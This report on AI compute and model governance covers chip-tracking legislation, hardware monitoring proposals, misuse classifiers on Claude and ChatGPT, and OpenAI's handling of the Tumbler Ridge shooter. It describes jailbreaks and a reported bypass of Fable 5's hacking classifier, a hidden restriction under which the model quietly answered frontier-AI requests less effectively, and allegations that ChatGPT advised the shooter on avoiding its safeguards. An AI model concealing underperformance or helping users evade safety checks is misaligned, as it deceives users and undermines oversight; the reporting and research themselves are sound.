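The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Foster, the bill's co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

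Foster wants the bill to pass, so this account alone would not settle the question, but Nvidia's conduct supports it. In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software uses signal delay along with other data from the servers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the software mandatory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. According to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026), the software already covered more than 100,000 chips, and its records are used in audits by the Commerce Department. Because the largest manufacturer plans to require customers to use this method, it is hard to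 call it infeasible. The industry association could still be right about other companies' chips, or about sites that stay offline.

Nvidia gave no start date for the programme. It announced the programme three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, where he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia presented the programme as stronger oversight of how customers buy, deploy and use its technology, and it was also a way to show Congress that the company could police itself.

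Unlike a software company that checks licences, Nvidia gets paid whether or not a buyer later breaks the rules, and a strict check could reduce its sales. It has acted mainly because the alternative might be harsher, so it may become less willing if the pressure eases.

Supporters of the Act see no reason to leave the matter to Nvidia. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a non-profit that works on risks from AI, says that the bill requires no particular technology and that companies, rather than the government, would prove where the chips are. Data centres with no internet connection could use on-site audits. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Banking Committee, said that any chip that leaves the country "should be tagged".

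### Where the bill stands

In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42–0 on 26 March, according to the legislative record reproduced on wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Banks, said a package of amendments to the Senate version would include the Act.

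By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, and negotiators then had to agree on a single text. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions.

Reports from early December differ on how far the chip measures had got. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to include three chip bills in the defense bill, among them the Chip Security Act, and that Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's milder description, that Scott "signaled his support" for measures lawmakers wanted in the bill. The two accounts are compatible. The main obstacle was gone, but on 4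 December the final text had not appeared and neither chamber had voted on it.

The Act will probably pass as part of the defence bill, but a late change is possible. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied to have another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill. The final wording may also differ from the committee's version. Faisal describes a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring, which would let the Commerce Department choose not to require pings. If the one-year deadline survives and the president signs the bill around the end of December, the department will have until about the end of 2027.

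### Proposals to monitor what chips compute

Some researchers want the hardware to do much more than report its location. They hope that governments could one day sign a treaty limiting the most powerful AI systems, and that chips could help prove that everyone was keeping to it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the published proposals and sorted them into 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification or enforcement. Ansari then rated each one from "currently deployable" to "speculative", using the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. The following seven show the range:

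| Mechanism | Purpose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Workload classification by cloud companies | Tell AI training from other computing | Deployable where customers cooperate |
| Power monitoring | Find large clusters of chips | Deployable for rough detection |
| Location checks in software | Show that a chip is near an approved site | Near-term |
| Counters on the chip | Record how much computing it has done | Needs research |
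| Cryptographic proof of training | Show how a developer trained a model | Needs research |
| Off-switch on the chip | Stop a chip whose licence has expired | Needs research |
| Joint approval by several governments | Block a training run unless all of them sign | Speculative |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. The ones that work today mostly rely on a cloud company's records or on inspectors, and a government that meant to cheat could falsify the records or keep the inspectors out. Counters on the chip would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If work started now, they would be widespread sometime between 2032 and the end of 2034. Meanwhile, the plan depends on a handful of companies making nearly all advanced chips, and China is spending heavily to end its dependence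 on them.

The ratings are one researcher's reading of other people's papers, so each mechanism's exact rating is debatable. But the overall pattern is convincing, because Ansari found no working prototypes for several mechanisms that policy papers discuss as if they were ready.

Even the deployable methods can produce many false alarms when AI training is rare. In one study, software used signals such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. If a cloud company ran 10,000 jobs, 100 of them AI training, and the software were equally accurate on both kinds, it would correctly flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others. Only 16% of the flagged jobs would be training, compared with 95% on a cluster where half the jobs were training. Nobody had systematically tested the software against customers who were trying to disguise their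 work, and Ansari found no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use.

It is also hard to tell whether a model is dangerous just from knowing that a chip is training it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, and a small model adapted from a large one may never cross a computing threshold. Start-ups have trained modest models on machines spread across continents, so there is no single large cluster to find. When people use a finished model, harmless and dangerous questions differ in their wording, which a counter on the chip doesn't record.

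### Chips that stop working

The enforcement proposals most resemble digital rights management. In one scheme, a chip would need a regularly renewed licence and would drop to 1% of its normal performance if the licence expired. Another would put thousands of small security blocks on each chip, any of which could stop the chip. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for good protection against tampering.

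A chip that needs permission to run could also fail because of a licensing error, as Windows computers did when Microsoft's servers wrongly rejected genuine copies. A similar error with AI chips could stop hospital software or bank fraud checks in many countries at once. The Chip Security Act avoids this danger through its clause on kill switches.

All of these systems have the weakness of every digital lock, which is that the owner has the device. Existing security features on AI chips protect cloud customers from one another. They were never meant to protect a chip from its owner. Location checks share the problem, because someone with physical access might extract a chip's secret key and so make its answers worthless as proof of identity. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each chip by its own hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. (This has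 nothing to do with fingerprint matching on video sites.)

How much tampering matters depends on who does it. Ansari distinguishes companies that want to avoid a fee, criminal groups with money and expertise, and governments with specialised laboratories. Good engineering can make cheating more expensive than complying for the first two groups. A government could probably defeat the protection on any single chip, but doing so on thousands would be extremely expensive. Ansari is more concerned that a state could secretly alter the design or manufacture of a whole production run.

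Ansari therefore considers tamper evidence the realistic standard. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work in a similar way, looking for signs that a country has interfered with declared nuclear material. A seal does not have to be unbreakable if breaking it leads to an inspection. This could never have worked for DVD encryption, because nobody was going to inspect the players in people's homes. Inspectors could feasibly visit a few thousand data centres, provided that the host governments let them in.

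### Privacy and control

A ping alone shows roughly how far away a chip is, but not its exact address or the data it is processing. Nvidia's tool also uses other information from the servers, so how intrusive it is depends on what Nvidia collects and how long the company keeps it. A cloud company might reasonably worry about letting its supplier continuously monitor its business. CSET's independent operator would help, since it could confirm a chip's location without passing the other information to Nvidia.

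Monitoring workloads would be far more intrusive, because it concerns what customers do with their machines. Researchers have proposed several ways to protect privacy. A sealed area of the chip could confirm one fact, such as the total computing used in a training run, without revealing the model or the data. Cryptographic proofs could do something similar, though they currently need too much computing for large models. Location pings could be anonymous. Ansari warns that each of these gives up some certainty for privacy, and no design yet fully provides both.

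Better engineering would not remove the political objection to a remote off-switch. Most of the companies that design these chips are American, so the switch would give the US government power over other countries' hospitals, banks and armies. Some designs would require a majority of several governments to approve any use of it, but nobody has worked out how this would operate in practice. The Chip Security Act avoids the problem by leaving every chip running wherever it is, so a smuggler willing to risk detection still gets a working chip.

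## Misuse classifiers on Claude and ChatGPT

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can inspect users' requests, whereas a location check shows only which country a chip is in. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, notes that the company had first considered models this strong too dangerous for the public because they were so good at finding software flaws.

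When a classifier flags a request to Fable in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, automatically answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic explains that developers who use Fable through its programming interface (API) get a refusal with a reason unless they have turned on this fallback.

A fallback is a milder penalty than a refusal, since someone who asks about a blood test still gets a good answer. But the weaker model also receives the dangerous requests, so the fallback protects the public only if that model can't help much with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 makes this argument about hacking. The classifiers fired consistently across the company's hacking tests, so an attacker who uses Fable 5.1 gets roughly the help that Opus 4.8 would give.

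### How written rules train a classifier

A classifier of this kind starts with a document, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that lists the kinds of content to block and to allow. In the method the company published in 2025, a language model writes many sample questions and answers for each rule, some forbidden and some harmless, and rephrases them in other languages and styles. Each sample gets its label from the rule that produced it. Developers then train a smaller model on the labelled samples to predict the labels of new exchanges.

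To cover hacking, Anthropic also collected real examples of forbidden exchanges and altered them to resemble attempts to get past the filter. It then used automated attackers to look for gaps and added what they found to the training data. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

OpenAI described a related design when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model decides whether an answer falls into a forbidden category.

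Unlike fingerprint matching, this method can catch a dangerous request that nobody has made before. It also lets a company change its policy by rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier. Its weakness is that the classifier learns from the samples and never applies the rules directly. A badly drafted rule produces thousands of badly labelled samples, much as one false reference file can produce thousands of false copyright claims.

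The rules themselves need many distinctions. Anthropic divides cybersecurity into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
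| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow |

Security professionals routinely break into systems, with the owner's permission, to test their defences. They do the same things as criminals, and a classifier can't detect whether the owner has given permission.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it thinks are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers miss fewer dangerous ones. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

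The margin also makes attempts to get round the classifier, known as "jailbreaks", less useful. Many jailbreaks work only on one narrow kind of request. If the classifier's boundary is set so that it also blocks many harmless requests, someone who gets slightly past it will usually reach something harmless, such as routine security advice. The company still has to watch for a universal jailbreak, which would allow a whole class of harmful behaviour. Outside testers found none in more than 1,000 hours before the launch, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

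Anthropic chose to block almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, because it had not finished a more precise classifier and did not want to delay the model by weeks or months. It gave captopril as an example of useful research that can look dangerous. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

This choice was defensible for a few weeks. Biologists could still use Opus, which was all they'd had before, and everyone else got the new model sooner. It becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts, because people in other fields move on to better tools while biologists wait.

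### A bypass and three weeks offline

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to selected security partners. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for all users on 1 July.

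The company's tests suggested that the danger had been small, because several weaker models found the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and warned that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

BridgeMind, a benchmark project, reran its coding tests the day after Fable came back, according to a blog post at rentierdigital.xyz. Nine of the twelve debugging tasks went to Opus and scored zero, so the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Twelve tasks are too few to give a reliable rate, and a fallback is not really a failure. But Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use, so the result fits the company's warning.

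The episode gave Anthropic a strong reason to block too much. One publicised miss, which may not have helped any attacker, took its best model off the market for almost three weeks. Anthropic loses a little goodwill when it wrongly flags a debugging request. Websites that receive copyright notices face a similar imbalance and usually remove the material.

### A lock on the model's own abilities

The biology and hacking classifiers protect the public from Anthropic's customers, while the distillation classifier also protects Anthropic. A rival that collects enough of Fable's answers can train a cheaper model to imitate it. The answers are therefore valuable, like a film on a DVD, and the classifier limits what a paying customer may do with them.

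Anthropic gives a safety reason for this. It says it has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities for competing models in authoritarian countries, and that the developers of those models might release them without safeguards. The reason is plausible, but a company protecting its profits would do the same thing, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive matters.

A further restriction, on requests for help with building frontier AI models, raised the same doubt more sharply. According to Fable's 319-page system card, the model would answer such requests less effectively without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

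Researchers were furious. Goldman reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Anthropic apologised within two days and switched to a visible fallback.

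In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the hidden version indefensible, because every researcher who got a poor answer would wonder whether the model had held back. There was still a real argument for secrecy. Mowshowitz points out that a visible fallback tells attackers which requests the classifier catches, so they can keep adjusting until one gets through. To compensate, the company has to flag a much wider range of requests. Anthropic also said that visibility would mean more false positives. Mowshowitz's view is still the better one, because the 0.03% figure would have reassured only people who already trusted the company, and Sony BMG's hidden software had shown how quickly a company can lose such trust.

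### What the error figures measure

Anthropic expected fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, and its early data matched that estimate. Independent testers found much higher rates in some subjects, and the newsletter *The Batch* collected their results in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. None of the published figures is a false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifiers flag.

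| Figure | What it measures | Why it isn't a false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% (Anthropic) | Real sessions with at least one fallback | It combines correct and mistaken flags |
| About 8% (Artificial Analysis) | Tasks in a set of ten tests that fell back, mostly in science | The tasks are not a sample of ordinary use |
| Nearly 100% (Vals AI) | Biology and cybersecurity test questions that Fable refused | It covers only the subjects that Anthropic chose to restrict |
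| About 35% (Agents' Last Exam) | Long test tasks that Fable refused | It depends on how much science the test contains |
| About 85% (Anthropic) | The fall in biology fallbacks after the August update, in the company's testing | It gives a change without the level before or after |

A false-positive rate depends on which requests count as harmless, and that can reasonably be judged either by the user's intent or by what Anthropic meant to block. Suppose, using invented figures, that Fable has a million sessions and 50,000 of them fall back. If only 100 of those came from users who meant harm, then 49,900 harmless sessions lost access to the best model, or about 5% of all harmless sessions. But suppose 30,000 of the 50,000 involved work that Anthropic intended to block, such as authorised break-in tests. Those flags were correct by the company's definition, so only 20,000 were mistakes, or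 about 2% of the sessions it meant to leave alone.

Anthropic generally uses the second definition, which is right for judging whether the classifier follows its rules. The first is more relevant to an honest security tester who can't get their work done. Under either definition, if harmful sessions are rare and fewer than 5% of all sessions fall back, the share of harmless sessions that fall back by mistake can't be much above 5%.

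An average over all users also hides those who have the most trouble. Fable scored 75.14% on Vals AI's overall index when Opus answered the questions Fable refused, and 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change lowered Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. The 37.6-point drop came from questions that Fable refused and Opus got right. Content ID's figures are similarly good overall but bad for people who post free classical music.

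For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. People could then ask Fable everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or school biology with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less.

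The 85% cut doesn't show how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't give a detection rate.

### What the later system cards add

Fable 5.1 followed in September. Its system card reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at hacking, but it now let anyone ask Fable to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have. This permission did not extend to compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from.

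The card also describes a test that comes close to measuring false positives. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two earlier models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. It then tested how many of these sessions each classifier would block. Fable 5.1's classifier blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Claude Sonnet 5's.

This is much better evidence than a fallback rate, because an AI model other than the classifier first judged the requests harmless. But if that model makes the same mistakes as the classifier, it will leave out some of the harmless sessions that the classifier wrongly blocks, and the measured rate will be too low. Human experts could check a few hundred of its judgements. The test also covers only defensive computer work, so it can't estimate errors in biology, where Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's safeguards.

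The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* still warns that many queries about biology and cybersecurity go to less capable models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 has no such fallback for biology because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. Opus 5 also scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index, one point more than Fable 5 with its fallbacks, which means that many people who lost access to Fable for a question lost little.

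### What the monitoring has caught

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a report on misuse it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The report covers cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance, propaganda and weapons research. Anthropic describes the cases as the most notable ones, not typical misuse.

In many of the hacking cases, the purpose was unmistakable. A group that the company links to Russian espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, including Ukrainian government bodies and makers of drone parts. Criminals believed to belong to the ShinyHunters extortion gang stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company and published it to force a payment.

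The five biology cases were less clear. In one, a researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude used it to study highly dangerous bird flu, including how the virus adapts to mammals. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered this "clearly dual use" because it could help scientists spot a natural pandemic strain early or help someone make the virus worse. McPhillips writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users in these cases bypassed regional blocks and hid the purpose of their research.

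Anthropic closed the accounts but wrote in its report, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* repeats a remark by Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, who called it "an incredibly nuanced situation". Someone in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude, and a scientist whose honest questions keep triggering a filter may start to disguise them. Concealment is therefore weak evidence of a weapons programme, though it is still a reason to investigate.

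Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. His description goes well beyond Anthropic's own conclusion, though he may have good grounds for it. Anthropic did not name the researchers or their institutions, which protects people who may be innocent but also prevents outsiders from checking either view.

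The report includes only one case of misuse on Fable or the Mythos models, and it was distillation. This is encouraging, but Fable was available for about nine weeks of the nine months covered, and the monitoring may have missed other cases.

Monitoring at this depth also requires the company to keep conversations. Anthropic stores all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic from businesses and from people who use the models through cloud companies. It says it doesn't train models on this data and logs every time an employee looks at it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable because Anthropic would have kept the test's secret questions on its servers.

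### Who gets fewer restrictions

Trusted access is meant for people whose legitimate work looks dangerous. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 first to companies in Project Glasswing, a scheme for organisations that defend important software. Anthropic now has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted biologists looser safeguards on several Claude models, and a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals. In September the cyber programme covered Opus 5, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos 5.1.

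OpenAI's scheme depends more on individual identity. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber along with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for a whole team, and some security researchers could apply for more permissive models. OpenAI could reroute suspicious requests to the older GPT-5.2. It warned that ordinary development work might trigger this, and developers soon complained that it had. They had to show an identity document to regain access to the model they were paying for.

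An identity check mainly deters people who fear being caught. It can't establish what a verified person will do next. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies the gang was attacking. With that record, this person might have passed for a security researcher. The gang also used a stolen AI key for about three weeks, so an approved account is worth stealing too. A company that grants trusted access still has to monitor how people use it.

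The schemes favour people with an employer to vouch for them. Anthropic planned to begin its biology programme with a small number of researchers from life science organisations. A retired toxicologist or a student in a country with few research institutes may have an equally good reason to apply but much less chance of approval.

People who don't qualify can complain but have little power to overturn a flag. When Anthropic apologised for its hidden restriction, it invited users who thought a flag was wrong to click a thumbs-down button, send feedback from its coding tool or, for API requests, fill in an appeal form. It promised that these reports would help it tune the classifiers, but not that it would decide any particular case or meet a deadline. YouTube's dispute process does have deadlines, although it lets the claimant judge its own claim.

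A slow appeal would be little use for a single question, since the user has usually moved on within minutes. It would make more sense to let users who report repeated false flags ask for a review of all of them together, and to adjust the safeguards on their accounts if the complaint is justified.

### Whether a bypass is illegal

Bypassing DVD encryption can be illegal even for someone who only wants to watch a film they own. It is much less clear whether bypassing an AI misuse classifier is illegal. Section 1201 protects measures that control access to a copyrighted work, while a misuse classifier controls a model's output. The blocked output probably has no copyright, because American law requires a human author. The model's software is copyrighted, but someone who gets past the classifier with a cleverly worded question never gets a copy of it.

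Ordinary anti-hacking law is also a poor fit. In 2021 the Supreme Court held, in the case of a police sergeant who had looked up a licence plate for money, that a person who is allowed to use a computer system does not break the federal anti-hacking law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer with a valid account who gets past a classifier is probably in a similar position, unlike someone who uses a stolen API key. Anyone who uses the model's answer to prepare an attack may commit a serious crime, however they obtained it.

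AI companies' terms of use forbid uses such as weapons work and training competing models. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School argued in 2024 that these terms have weak legal backing. Their main reason is that a copyright licence requires copyrighted material, and neither a model's parameters nor its answers are likely to qualify. A company could instead sue for breach of contract, but federal copyright law may block a claim that would create copyright-like control over material that copyright doesn't protect.

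Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended accounts but had never gone to court to enforce these terms. They expected the bans on building competing products to be even weaker than the bans on harmful use. They accepted that weak terms leave companies with fewer tools against misuse, but preferred that legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid.

The argument is persuasive about copyright and less certain about contract, since courts disagree about how far federal law displaces private agreements. It has the most practical force for open-weight models, where the licence may be the developer's only remaining means of control. Film studios needed a law because their customers already had the discs, whereas a company that hosts its model can stop serving a user. The distillation classifier matters because it lets Anthropic enforce a rule against rivals without first finding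 out whether a court would enforce it.

### The exemption for AI research

People who test AI systems in good faith could still worry about the law. In the rulemaking that ended in 2024, researchers asked the Copyright Office for an exemption to bypass protections on generative AI models when looking for bias and other harmful output. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the idea.

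The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The Office accepted that the research was important but found that section 1201 was not blocking it. The researchers' main problem was that companies could close their accounts or refuse them access, which an exemption would not have changed. The Office also seemed to doubt that cleverly worded prompts count as breaking a digital lock.

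Researchers therefore did not get the exemption, but the Office's reading gives them some reassurance. Their protection is incomplete because courts don't have to follow that reading, and some tests involve more than typing prompts. Since there is no exemption to renew, the round that opened in June 2026 will revisit the matter only if someone files a new petition with fresh evidence of harm.

### A safe harbour for testers

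Closing a researcher's account can end a project, just as a lawsuit can. In early 2024 the artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney, an image generator, would produce near-copies of frames from famous films, and Midjourney banned the accounts used in the research. The company was entitled to choose its customers, but the bans also removed someone who had found a serious flaw in its product.

That March, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for such work, and several hundred people signed an open letter in support. Under the proposal, companies would promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and responsibly report what they find. They would also promise not to close those people's accounts, or at least to give them a fair appeal. To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, an independent body such as a university could decide who qualifies.

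One objection is that attackers would call themselves researchers. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring testers to follow disclosure rules and avoid harming other users, and it would not protect anyone who used a flaw to commit a crime. A company could also suspend a suspicious account and restore it after a quick independent review, which would inconvenience a tester much less than a permanent ban. In subjects such as biological weapons, where publishing a working bypass could be dangerous, testers should report it privately and wait for a fix.

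Trusted access can't replace a safe harbour, because it gives people a model with fewer safeguards. Someone who wants to know whether the public version wrongly refuses nurses, or lets a dangerous request through, has to test that version. Companies invite some of this testing. Anthropic runs a programme through the security platform HackerOne for people who find ways round Fable's hacking safeguards. It has welcomed such help much more clearly than the music industry did when it threatened Edward Felten over a paper.

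But that programme covers dangerous requests that got through, and nobody has set up an equivalent for the harmless ones that Fable blocked. An outside group could do this fairly easily. It would collect several thousand ordinary questions from nurses, toxicologists and network engineers, have experts in each field agree on which are harmless, and send them to every new model. It would then publish a false-positive rate for each profession.

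## When AI companies report users to the police

Most flags on ChatGPT or Claude lead to nothing worse than a weaker answer or a closed account. Occasionally the company also tells the police, who can then turn up at the home of someone flagged by mistake, but people can die if the company misses a real threat. Much of the argument over when AI companies should report users concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and a ChatGPT account that OpenAI had closed eight months earlier.

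### The account that OpenAI closed

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account in June 2025, after its user described scenarios involving gun violence. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from the company's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI closed the account, but it saw no "credible and imminent planning", so it did not tell the police.

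On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, shot dead her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, injured dozens of others and died by suicide. When her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account after the ban. The company's system for catching banned users who return had not connected the two accounts.

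Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in a letter to the town in April, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points out that OpenAI's statement on community safety, published a few days later, did not mention Tumbler Ridge.

By then the lawsuits against OpenAI had begun. The mother of a survivor sued in British Columbia on 9 March (Tech Newsday, *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026), and families sued in the United States on 29 April (Michigan Public, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). Witnesses announced 30 more suits in early September, and the province's premier blamed OpenAI for them, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province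 sued in San Francisco on 21 September. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) says the province wants money for costs such as a replacement school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

OpenAI concedes a good deal of what happened, but the most damaging claims are still only allegations:

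| | What OpenAI concedes | What plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| The review in June 2025 | Reviewers considered a report to the police, and the company made none | Safety staff recommended a report, and Altman and other leaders overruled them |
| The danger | The chats broke its rules but fell short of its threshold for a report | Moderators saw an imminent risk of serious harm |
| The second account | OpenAI found it only after the shooting | OpenAI's protections were "inadequate and unenforced" |
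| A report today | Under its new rules, it would tell the police about the first account | One phone call could have prevented the shooting |

The claim that OpenAI's leaders overruled their staff comes from people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, and no court has tested it. No one can show that a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack the following February. Officers might have visited, found no crime and left, but they might also have known things about the household that OpenAI could not have known.

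The two sides also disagree about what ChatGPT told the shooter. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reports that a Mother Jones investigation found ChatGPT had discussed shootings with her and advised her on avoiding its safeguards. OpenAI responds that the plaintiffs quote selectively. According to the company's own count, cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also says that she complained about its newer, safer answers and that her use then fell by over 90%.

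Those figures help OpenAI against the charge that ChatGPT willingly assisted a killer, but less on the question of whether the company should have noticed her, since few people can have been refused 1,800 times. OpenAI has not told Mother Jones whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

OpenAI asked the court to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed, citing the police investigation, Canadian privacy law and an American statute on stored communications. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three reasons on 3 December. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) notes that the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. Corley ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints publicly on 8 December, with any guidance on making weapons removed. She gave the two sides more time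 to argue over the complete logs.

OpenAI wants the cases dismissed. In September it argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the families' claims, because most of the evidence is there and the shooting involved the province's own policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The province replied that OpenAI decided in the United States not to call the police (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In a motion that became public on 7 December with most of its redactions removed, OpenAI argues more broadly that it had no legal duty to call them.

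### Therapists, chatbots and the duty to warn

American law does not normally require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime. The best-known exception concerns therapists, and *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes how it arose. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric patient at the University of California, told his doctors that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They informed the campus police, who questioned him and let him go, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a reasonably identifiable person if they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person.

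Twenty-nine states now require therapists to break a patient's confidence to prevent violence. Another 17 allow it but do not require it, and four have no such rule.

OpenAI says it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn. It takes a similar position in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

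The comparison with therapists is weak in several respects. A therapist has training, meets the patient and can ask what a remark meant, while OpenAI's reviewers see only text from someone they have never met. Poddar's doctors also knew whom he wanted to kill, but someone who fantasises about shooting people at a school may name nobody.

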